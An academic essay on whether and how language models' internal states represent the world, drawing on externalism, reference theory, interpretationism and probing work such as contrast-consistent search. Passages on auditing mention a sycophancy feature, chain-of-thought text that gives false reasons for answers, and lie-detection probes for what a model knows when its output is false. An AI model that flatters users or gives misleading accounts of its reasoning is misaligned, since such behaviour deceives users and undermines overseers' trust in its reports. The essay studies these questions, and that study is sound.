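A better experiment would use cases where the two structures differ. In English text, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the activations so that the step from "Australia" to "Canberra" resembles the step from "France" to "Paris", which improves the match with the facts, or do the same for "Sydney", which improves the match with the text. If the first change improves the model's performance more across many such cases, the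 model relies on a structure that matches the world. The standard of performance should again depend on training. A model that has only been pretrained should be judged on whether it produces likely text, and a model fine-tuned to give true answers should be judged on whether its answers are true. The same activations could therefore pass the test under one standard and fail it under the other.

### Agreement between models

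Comparing models trained on different kinds of data could also help show whether they represent words or the world. Photographs don't reflect writers' habits, or at least not in the same way, so a structure found in both a text model and an image model is more likely to come from the things that both kinds of data are about. Jiaang Li and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They could fit linear maps between the two groups' activation spaces, and larger models matched better. In 2023, Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map from an image model's activations into a language model's input was often enough for the language model to caption the image correctly.

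The Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues generalises from such results. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest and a strong reading of it. On the modest reading, models converge on the same statistics of whatever generates their data, and on the strong reading, they are discovering the structure of reality. Only the strong reading needs a theory of content, because two models that both group wolves with dogs might each be representing the animals or only the contexts in which pictures and mentions of them occur.

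Researchers can also overestimate how much two models agree if they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Bigger models have more layers, so they have more chances of an accidental match. If any two layers have a 1% chance of looking well matched by accident, and the comparisons are independent, two models with four layers each have about a 15% chance of at least one accidental match in 16 comparisons. With twelve layers each, there are 144 comparisons and the chance is about 76%. Agreement would therefore seem to grow with size even if the models had nothing in common.

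The agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues was more local. They suggest that models converge on local structures that matter for their tasks, a view they call Aristotelian, in contrast to Platonic. Landau and Keren take this to show that the philosophical problem has practical consequences, because researchers who infer content from agreement alone can mistake a larger number of coincidences for a better grasp of reality. The surviving matches between text and images are still some evidence that text models learn more than writers' habits. But these matches are limited to groups of similar things, so they do not support claims that the models share an overall picture of the world.

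### Images, actions and checked answers

Unlike the octopus, many models in use in 2026 also learn from images, from operating software, and from tasks where a computer can check the result. The premise that a model has contact only with text is therefore false of these models, but this doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data would be far richer than any collection of text. But like a text model, it would receive only records of people's interactions with the world, and its training would only compare one stretch of recording with another. They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. In their view, CLIP connects words with pictures, but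 nothing in its training gave its states the function of tracking the things in the pictures. They accept the surprising result that a text-only chatbot can represent the world while a model like CLIP does not.

This may be too strict. A camera records a leaf's shape regardless of what people believe about leaves, so a state that helps a model predict such images has to depend on the leaf's actual shape in a way that a state for predicting text does not. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves mention in a footnote the objection that a model can access properties such as shape more directly through images. If pretraining on text was suspect because it rewards common errors, pretraining on photographs is less suspect, at least for the properties that photographs show.

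Robots raise a similar question about action. SayCan, a system from 2022, used a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The model learned nothing from whether the robot brought the apple, so the robot's body made no difference to what the model's states had been selected for. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer systems, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from combinations of images, language, body positions and actions. Training these systems, by contrast, keeps some of their internal states because those states help the system choose actions that have the right results. A history of success with real objects is as plausible for these states as it is for those of an animal that learns.

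Training on checked answers falls in between. Suppose a model writes a program, a computer runs it on a set of tests, and the training reinforces whatever led to a pass. The result doesn't depend on what any rater believes about the program. If everyone wrongly expected a line of code to work, the test would still fail. The objection that fine-tuning selects only for human beliefs therefore has much less force here, and so does Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed connections, although people did choose the tests. But the gain is limited to what the check depends on. Running a program tests how the program behaves, not whether the model's states for Warsaw or for coconuts have changed their function. And when the check compares the model's answer with an answer key, the training depends on the beliefs of whoever wrote the key, just as it depended on the rater's beliefs before.

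Combining a language model with memory, search and other tools also makes it less clear whether the content belongs to a state of the model or to a state of the whole system as it works through a task. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content from different histories.

A model's states might also have content that matches no human concept, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike ours. This could happen when a model is trained to write programs that pass tests. If the tests for a sorting program never include an empty list, a program that sorts correctly and one that fails only on empty lists will earn the same reward. A state that helped produce both programs might represent correct sorting, or it might represent "sorts every non-empty list", a property that programmers have no word for and that training gave the model no reason to distinguish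 from correct sorting.

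## How an internal state could refer to a particular person, place or thing

The content "sorts every non-empty list" is general, because it applies to anything with the right property. Researchers also say that states represent particular things, such as one city or one bridge. This adds a difficulty, because a state that responds to a thing's properties would respond the same way to an exact duplicate. Philosophers faced the same difficulty with names, and many concluded that what a name refers to depends largely on facts outside the person using it.

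### Names and chains of use

According to an older theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description its user associates with it. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, retells a counterexample from a 2024 paper by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. He knows nothing else about Peano. It was Kurt Gödel who proved this, so according to the theory, Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel and what Luke said is true. But Luke seems to have said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

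Saul Kripke proposed instead that somebody first gives a name to its bearer, and other people then learn the name from one another. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke learned the name from the article, its writer learned it from other people, and this chain goes back to Peano himself. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside its user's mind.

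Kripke required that each person who picks up a name along the chain intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they are not referring to the emperor when they use it for the aardvark.

### Applying externalism to networks

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank whose neural network, SmartCredit, gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The arithmetic inside the network is not enough to explain this, because the same network trained on different data could have predicted people's political affiliation or favourite films. The network's history explains more, because programmers adjusted SmartCredit until its outputs came close to the scores that human assessors had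 given in millions of old cases.

Cappelen and Dever think that externalist theories fit networks once we remove the parts that only make sense for humans. For names, they use the idea of a mental file, a store of information that someone keeps under a name. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) report in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the resulting principle is that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The principle requires no intention, and it can apply to an internal state as easily as to a word if the network stores the information in that state. It is less clear that the principle gives the same answer as Kripke about Luke, whose only piece of information about "Peano" derives from something Gödel did.

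Mandelkern and Linzen's account is closer to how people refer. In reply to the worry behind the octopus argument, they say that people have already used the strings in a model's training data to refer to things, so a model can pick up "Peano" from them much as Luke picked it up from the article. As Baggio and Murphy (2024) describe in *On the referential capacity of language models*, Mandelkern and Linzen contrast the model with ants whose trail happens to spell out Luke's sentence. The ants have said nothing about Peano, because their trail lacks the history of use behind a model's output. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that Kripke's intention may be necessary, but they think it would have to be minimal, such as a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They leave open whether models can have it.

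### Identical weights, different people

The best-known thought experiment for externalism is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, from 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This was true even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, when the difference could not have come from the speakers' beliefs.

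The same can happen with models. Suppose that people on the two planets have written exactly the same texts, character for character. On Earth "Peano" is the name of Giuseppe Peano, and on Twin Earth it is the name of another man who led a parallel life. Engineers on each planet then train a model of the same design. Training is a procedure $T$ that takes the text $D$ and some random settings $s$, such as the starting weights, and returns the final weights:

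$$\theta = T(D, s)$$

If $D$ and $s$ are the same on both planets, so are $\theta$ and every activation $h(x;\theta)$ that the models compute for a prompt $x$. Probes and interventions therefore can't distinguish the two models, as with the random copy of a trained model. But if externalism is right, the states that store information about "Peano" refer to one man in the first model and to another in the second, so we can't find out which man they refer to by inspecting the network alone.

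Whether a state is accurate can depend on this difference. Suppose writers on both planets report that Peano was left-handed. This is true of the man on Earth, but the writers on Twin Earth have copied a biographer's mistake. The same pattern of activation is then correct in Earth's model and a misrepresentation in Twin Earth's.

Something similar happens when two copies of a model run on two computers and receive the same request. Each creates a file called "ledger" and later writes that the ledger is complete. The weights and the text are identical, and so are the activations, apart from small rounding differences, but the two copies have written about different files. We can tell which file each copy wrote about by finding out which computer it was using. Similarly, a record of where the training text came from can supply the fact about "Peano" that is missing from the activations.

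Inspection can still show how a network groups names. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are names for the same author. Suppose that removing one direction from a model's activations leaves it unable to give his birthplace under either name, but doesn't change its answers about other authors. Then the two names probably share a representation. If they have separate representations, the model may resemble someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star. On Kripke's account, both names refer to Twain either way. The experiment shows whether information the model has under one name is available under the other, which researchers often need to know.

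### Whether reference needs an intention

Ostertag objects that the history of a word is not enough to fix its reference, even when people use it. History explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because XYZ played no part in the history of our word. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was also present whenever anyone used the word in front of some H₂O. Deferring to chemists doesn't help much, because their use of "water" varies. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept water with the usual mixture of isotopes, but in some experiments the isotopes matter. Names have the same problem, since a person, like Quine's rabbit, is never present without their parts.

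This is a good objection to the claim that history is sufficient, but it isn't specific to models. Whatever made "water" refer to H₂O was already in place when people wrote the training text, and a model might inherit that reference without having to fix it again. The harder question is whether inheriting a word's reference takes an intention. Ostertag points out that Kripke thought it did, and that anyone defending reference in models must therefore either find such intentions in them or show that Kripke was wrong.

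Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have no meaning without intentions and that models lack the right kind of intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people judge that Sita said something false, even though her words have a true reading that her listeners would naturally choose. Her intention seems to determine which meaning "bat" had. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string could belong to many possible languages, and something has to connect the speaker to one of them. For example, a speaker in Toronto who mentions "the boot" is using a different convention from a speaker in London who means the trunk of a car.

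These intentions need not be conscious. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". They deny that a language model could have anything like this, partly because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has.

That is true only at the model's input. As Millière and Buckner note, later layers adjust each token's vector to its context, so the activation for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. Researchers can test whether there are two distinct states and whether each leads the model to write "bat" in the appropriate cases. If so, the model would have at least the causal half of an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still ask what makes one of these states about animals. But the same question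 arises for Sita's concepts, and a further intention can't answer it, because that intention would need content too. Their argument therefore applies mainly to a model's words. Nobody intends their neurons to refer to anything, so if internal states do refer, in people or in models, something other than intention must make them do so.

In their own version of the twin case, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights as a model trained on ours, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. An externalist can reply that people on Earth and Twin Earth aren't sensitive to the difference between H₂O and XYZ either. This reply works for subtle differences, but less well for large ones. A speaker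 of English* asked for a bat might bring an umbrella, while an English speaker would bring a bat, but the two text models would respond in the same way.

When a chatbot tells a user that bats are mammals that can fly, the user still learns something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this is because readers supply the meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence and choosing the reading that makes it relevant.

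Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compare models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the copier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new text from a model can derive its meaning from the human text behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that copies keep their meaning only if the process preserves what the author wrote. Lederman and Mahowald raise what may be a more serious problem: models can use new names for new things. If a model creates a file and names it "ledger", nobody has used that name for that file before, so there is no earlier use from which its reference could derive. They suggest that such cases would make sense if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. A user who reads the name and adopts it might complete the naming, but this would not explain cases where a model working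 on its own creates, mentions and deletes a file whose name no person ever sees.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy accept that the externalist argument has some force for proper names. They also recognise that it is hard to say a model's biography of Peano contains errors if "Peano" there refers to nobody. Their first objection is that externalists generalise from a narrow class of words. It is unclear what a chain of use for "democracy" would lead back to, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. This objection is useful for interpretability because most of the features that researchers label do not stand for individuals.

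Their second, more fundamental objection comes from the internalist view they favour, on which it is people who refer, by using words, and not the words themselves. A word is something like an instruction to a person's own systems for thinking and planning. People understand one another because these systems overlap, not because a chain ties each word to an object. Baggio and Murphy think language models lack the relevant systems, so the models do not refer on this view either.

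An internalist can say that the two Peano models do not differ in any way that a theory of language needs to explain. The problem with this view is that the sentence about left-handedness is true on one planet and false on the other, even though nothing differs inside the models or their readers. Baggio and Murphy hold that outputs are true or false only relative to the judgments of human readers. So that outputs can still be fact-checked, they suggest that the characters a model plays might count as members of our linguistic community, even if the model does not. That may be a sensible policy for reading chatbot output, but it does little to explain what internal states refer to, because a character has no activations apart from the model's.

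### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence that a model represents a particular thing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

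Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, emphasises that the model receives the name as a series of tokens, none of which stands for the bridge by itself. The feature therefore depends on how the tokens combine. It also responds to other languages and to photographs, so it is unlikely to represent just an English phrase.

These findings are consistent with the feature representing either the Golden Gate Bridge itself or any reddish suspension bridge with a certain setting and history. Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge looks similar, so if the feature stayed inactive on images of it, that would be better evidence for the first reading than activation on many more photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. No such test could fully settle the question, because a perfect duplicate of the Golden Gate Bridge would also activate the feature. An externalist would say the feature represents the bridge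 in San Francisco because that bridge was the source of the photographs and descriptions in the training data.

Amplifying the feature brought the bridge into the conversation, but not only as something for the model to describe or recommend. This odd behaviour suggests a further limit, which is that the feature alone does not record which individual has which property. A network needs some way to record this if it is to keep track of individuals.

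### Keeping individuals apart

An account of how internal states refer also needs to distinguish individuals who share a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem for Cappelen and Dever. Millions of people are called Muhammad, so a model's vector for the name may have no single person as its dominant source. Or the dominant source may be a famous boxer, and then the model would be referring to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

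This objection assumes that a model keeps one file for each name. Rhee's discussion of "Paris" suggests why training might produce several. In pretraining, the gradient of the loss for the score $z_v$ of each possible next token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}_{v=y}$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gave to $v$, and the last term is 1 for the token $y$ that actually came next and 0 for all others. Suppose a passage about a small city called Paris continues with "Texas", but the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" only 0.1. The gradient is 0.6 for "France" and −0.9 for "Texas". Training moves scores against the gradient, so it lowers the first and raises the second. To do well on many passages about both cities, the model has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart.

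A model could predict "Texas" without having a separate state for each city, for instance if words such as "cattle" and "county" raised the score for "Texas" directly. An intervention could help show whether a state stands for a particular person, place or thing. For example, Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist. Suppose a researcher copies the activation for "Jordan" from a passage about the player into one about the scientist. If the model's answers about his birthplace, height and employer all change to fit the player, the state probably stands for the player. If the model only talks more about sport, the state may stand for a topic.

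The Muhammad who wants his credit score probably does not appear in the training data, so the model has to build a state for him from the prompt. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in 2023 with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that language models mark each name and the matching place with related vectors, which they called binding IDs. When the researchers swapped these vectors, the models tended to swap the cities. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger reported that models find such pairs partly by their position in the list. Position becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where models rely more on other links between the paired items.

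Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a general formula for binding. A simple sum of vectors for "actor", "see" and "chef" would be the same whether the actor sees the chef or the chef sees the actor. They suggest that networks combine each word's vector $f_i$ with a vector $r_i$ for its role before adding:

$$H = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

Let "actor" be $(1, 2)$ and "chef" be $(3, 1)$, and let the roles of subject and object be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

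$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

whereas the plain sum is $(4, 3)$ for both. Multiplying either matrix by $(1, 0)$ recovers its subject.

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. With a learned linear map applied, the formula accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models, measured at the full stop, and over 90% in three models designed to produce text embeddings. This is substantial support, but only for one sentence pattern. The formula also binds words to grammatical roles rather than properties to individuals. In "the chef will see the chef", the same word fills both roles, so something else has to record that there are two chefs.

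This binding does not depend on the chains that connect names to the world. A model can distinguish Alice from Bob equally well whether they are the user's neighbours or characters in a story. An externalist can say that the model's temporary states refer to the neighbours because the user was writing about them, but the same states may refer to nobody if Alice and Bob are fictional.

### Rhee's machine-specific reference

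Rhee draws on interpretability findings to argue that language models refer in a way of their own. In Rhee's account, reference works through a "referential profile" rather than a single link between a word and an object. The profile is an organised set of ways to use an expression, draw inferences from it, correct mistakes about it and distinguish what it names from other things. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory. Models inherit traces of them from text, which training turns into patterns of weights and activations. Besides the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Rhee cites a 2022 study in which Damai Dai and colleagues found neurons in BERT that help it complete particular facts. The facts could be phrased in different ways, which suggests that these neurons respond to more than a fixed string.

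The evidence supports part of this. Some features respond to a thing under several names and descriptions and change what the model writes about it, as we would expect if models had such profiles. The proposal also plausibly explains how a model might settle on Paris in Texas rather than Paris in France, although Rhee illustrates this with examples and does not test it.

A profile may not amount to reference. Suppose a model's training text contains many sentences that credit "Peano" with Gödel's proofs, and almost nothing else about Peano. Its profile for the name will fit Gödel much better than Peano. If the profile determines what the name refers to, the model's "Peano" refers to Gödel, as the description theory that Luke's case was meant to refute would imply. Rhee wants to keep the externalist's chain, and says that profiles explain how inherited reference becomes usable in context.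 But then the chain determines which man the state is about, and the profile explains only what the model does with the name. The interventions are evidence only for the profile, since they would have the same results on Twin Earth.

Rhee also counts directions that make a model's text angrier or more consoling as evidence of "machine-specific referential organization", arguing that tone affects how people understand what a sentence is about. This stretches the term too far. By that standard, a feature that shortened the model's sentences might also count, since length affects how readers take a remark too. A theory of reference should be able to exclude such a feature, because it doesn't refer to anything.

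## Content as the best interpretation of the whole system, and the case of belief

The accounts so far try to explain what gives a single state its content, whereas interpretationism starts with the whole system. On this view, a system has exactly the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour and situation attributes to it. Someone who packs an umbrella whenever the forecast mentions rain believes the forecast and wants to stay dry, because that interpretation makes the most sense of what they do. A part of the system gets its content, if it has any, from what it contributes to the beliefs and desires of the whole.

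### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson named the project "radical interpretation" in 1973. His interpreter starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language and can observe only behaviour, including which sentences the speaker accepts in which circumstances. The interpreter therefore knows neither what the speaker believes nor what the sentences mean. If the speaker accepts a sentence on a dry day, the sentence may mean that it is raining and the speaker may be wrong, or it may mean something else. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and works out the meanings from there. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this assumption covers obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and allows for many errors about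 monetary policy.

In 1974, David Lewis described a version of radical interpretation in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis also understood charity differently from Davidson. He thought we should attribute to Karl even the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. The two principles can support different interpretations of a language model. Suppose again that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but everyone still writes that it is Warsaw. Davidson's principle counts against attributing this false belief to a model trained on that text, while Lewis's counts in favour, which seems more plausible.

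Nobody can collect all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything that a neural network computes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore describes a third version, computational interpretation. The interpreter works out a network's beliefs and goals from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment.

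A language model may not behave consistently enough to have beliefs or goals. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answers change with the wording of the question may resemble a person who neither quite believes something nor quite disbelieves it, which Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

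### Chalmers's thought logs

Chalmers thinks interpretability researchers should aim to find propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that Paris is in France, and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. Most interpretability research looks for concepts, but an auditor needs more than that. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An auditor who knows the complete proposition still needs to know the attitude. A model that believes banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

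Some philosophers deny that anything without a mind can have beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70 degrees.

He sets the challenge of building a thought logger, a system that takes the computational facts about a model and produces a running list of its attitudes. In his simplest example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log might never end, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. A practical log would have to leave out inactive beliefs or keep only the most significant ones. A better log would also record which attitudes were the model's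 reasons for others.

Chalmers compares several current methods with this ideal. Probes can sometimes find propositions, as they did for the squares of an Othello board. But to train a probe, researchers have to choose the proposition in advance and know when it is true. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) partly removed the need to choose each proposition in advance. They used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries and a third to detect which name belongs with which country, then combined the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". With 100 names and 20 countries, the three probes would cover 2,000 propositions.

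Another method, causal tracing, identifies the activations that matter most when a model completes a particular fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to find where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and then edited the model to put the tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when later researchers began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably make both connections, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

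Sparse autoencoders are better suited to a log because they don't need a list of properties in advance. But most of the entries would be concepts at best, and researchers would still need to work out how the model combines them into propositions. Some features may not even be concepts. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a person can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery. A log of active features could therefore mix what the model represents with descriptions of how it is behaving.

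Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. It already consists of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. Chalmers's main worry is that these sentences can include false reasons for an answer and leave out important ones.

Goals are the largest gap in this assessment. Researchers can train a probe for belief on statements labeled true or false, but they have no equally obvious label for a model's goals.

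### Putnam's permutation argument

Suppose researchers did find every sentence a model accepts. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that even this would not determine what the parts of those sentences refer to. His argument uses stand-ins, as Quine's does, and a world with three cities is enough to illustrate it. The permuted reading below replaces Paris with Rome, Rome with Tokyo, and Tokyo with Paris, and adjusts every predicate to match.

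| Expression | Standard reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Tokyo |
| "Tokyo" | Tokyo | Paris |
| "is in Europe" | true of Paris and Rome | true of Rome and Tokyo |
| "is north of" | Paris to Rome, Paris to Tokyo, Rome to Tokyo | Rome to Tokyo, Rome to Paris, Tokyo to Paris |

On the permuted reading, "Paris is in Europe" is about Rome, and it is still true because Rome is one of the two cities the new predicate applies to. "Tokyo is in Europe" is about Paris and is still false. "Rome is north of Tokyo" is about Tokyo and Paris, in that order, and is still true because that pair is on the new list. "Some city is not in Europe" is true because of Paris instead of Tokyo. Every other sentence in this small language also keeps its truth value.

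Interventions do not distinguish between the two readings either. Suppose a researcher replaces a model's state for "Paris" with its state for "Tokyo", and the model stops accepting that the city is in Europe. The standard reading predicts this because the researcher has replaced Paris with Tokyo, which is not in Europe. The permuted reading predicts it too, because on that reading the researcher has replaced Rome with Paris, and the predicate "in Europe" is reinterpreted so that it is true of Rome but not of Paris.

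Putnam also showed that each sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations on the standard and permuted readings, even though its parts refer to different things. If Rome had been in Africa, for example, "is in Europe" would have been true only of Paris on the standard reading and only of Rome on the permuted one, so "Rome is in Europe" would have been false on both.

Whether this is a problem for a thought log depends on what propositions are. Some philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. On this view, both readings attribute the same beliefs to the model, so the log is the same under either. Others think that a proposition is composed of concepts, in which case the two readings give different logs. An interpretationist who cares only about when whole beliefs are true can accept Putnam's argument, but a researcher who claims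 that one direction in a model stands for Paris needs a reply to it.

### Natural properties, causes and rationality

Lewis replied in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation assigns natural ones where possible. Whether a city is in Europe depends on its location, whereas the permuted predicate is true of a city if the city it stands in for is in Europe. The first property is less contrived. It is harder to rank the properties that a network might represent, because its training may make it useful to group things that seem unrelated to us.

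Another reply is that a causal chain of use links a model's state for "Paris" to Paris and not to Rome, as externalists say of names. Putnam objected that "reference depends on causes" is just one more sentence, and that a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" too. Lewis and others answered that the causal relation itself fixes reference, whatever our sentence about it means. This seems right to me, but it means the interpreter needs the history of the training text as well as the best reading of the model's behaviour.

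One might also require the model to be rational, so that its beliefs are consistent and its actions serve its goals given its beliefs. This doesn't help against Putnam, because a permutation keeps all the logical relations between sentences. It doesn't always fix beliefs and goals either. Suppose that the chess program picks whichever move has the highest expected value, and that it gives its queen move a probability $p$ of winning and $1-p$ of losing:

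$$V = p\,u(\text{win}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{loss})$$

If $p$ is 0.8, and the program values winning at 1 and losing at 0, then $V$ is 0.8. Suppose instead that the program gives the move a 0.2 probability of winning, and values losing at 1 and winning at 0. Then $V$ is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1$, which is again 0.8. If we reverse the program's beliefs and goals in this way for every move, it makes the same choices. So we can interpret it as trying to win, or as trying to lose but having badly mistaken beliefs about chess.

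*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this kind of worry to Chalmers. It argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint an interpreter can impose. If so, there is no single sequence of beliefs and desires for a thought log to recover, and the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify much stricter constraints.

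The objection is strong against an interpreter who relies only on behaviour and rationality. Chalmers allows more evidence, since he expects a theory of content to draw on what states carry information about as well as how the system uses them. In the chess example, suppose the program has an internal state that is high before most of its wins and low before most of its losses. If we read this state as the program's estimate of its chance of losing, the estimate is wrong most of the time. We can reject that reading by assuming, as Davidson's principle recommends, that the program's beliefs are mostly accurate. But this assumption would also make it hard to recognise a program whose beliefs really were that inaccurate.

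### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have looked for belief inside models more than for any other attitude. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier needed labelled statements, but an auditor also needs to know what a model believes when nobody knows the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method relies on the other half of Davidson's charity, the assumption that beliefs are consistent.

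The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which we can write as $x^+$ and $x^-$. Researchers record the model's activation for each text. They then subtract the average activation for "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, do the same for "No", and rescale both groups, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe assigns each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

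$$\mathcal{L} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Since a probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the inconsistent pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so researchers still have to decide which end of the direction corresponds to true.

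*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) reports that the method often reached over 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. This raised the hope that the method could show what a model knew when its output was false. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the probabilities are not the model's degrees of belief, because the second term rewards a probe for changing 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is.

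Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let $h$ be any property that a question either has ($h=1$) or lacks ($h=0$), such as containing an even number of letters. Take a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h$. The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so both terms are zero and the loss is at its minimum.

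The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that any of them is a simple linear probe. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. Many of the CCS probes then learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose judgments everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

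A third experiment described Alice's outlook in general terms, without giving her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her implied opinion of texts about companies. The same method had worked well on the original prompts. It seems to find whatever difference is most prominent in the activations, whether or not that difference is truth. Simpler methods that look for the largest difference, with no consistency requirement, gave similar results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair but acknowledges that the most prominent difference left after the "Yes" and "No" adjustment may not be knowledge.

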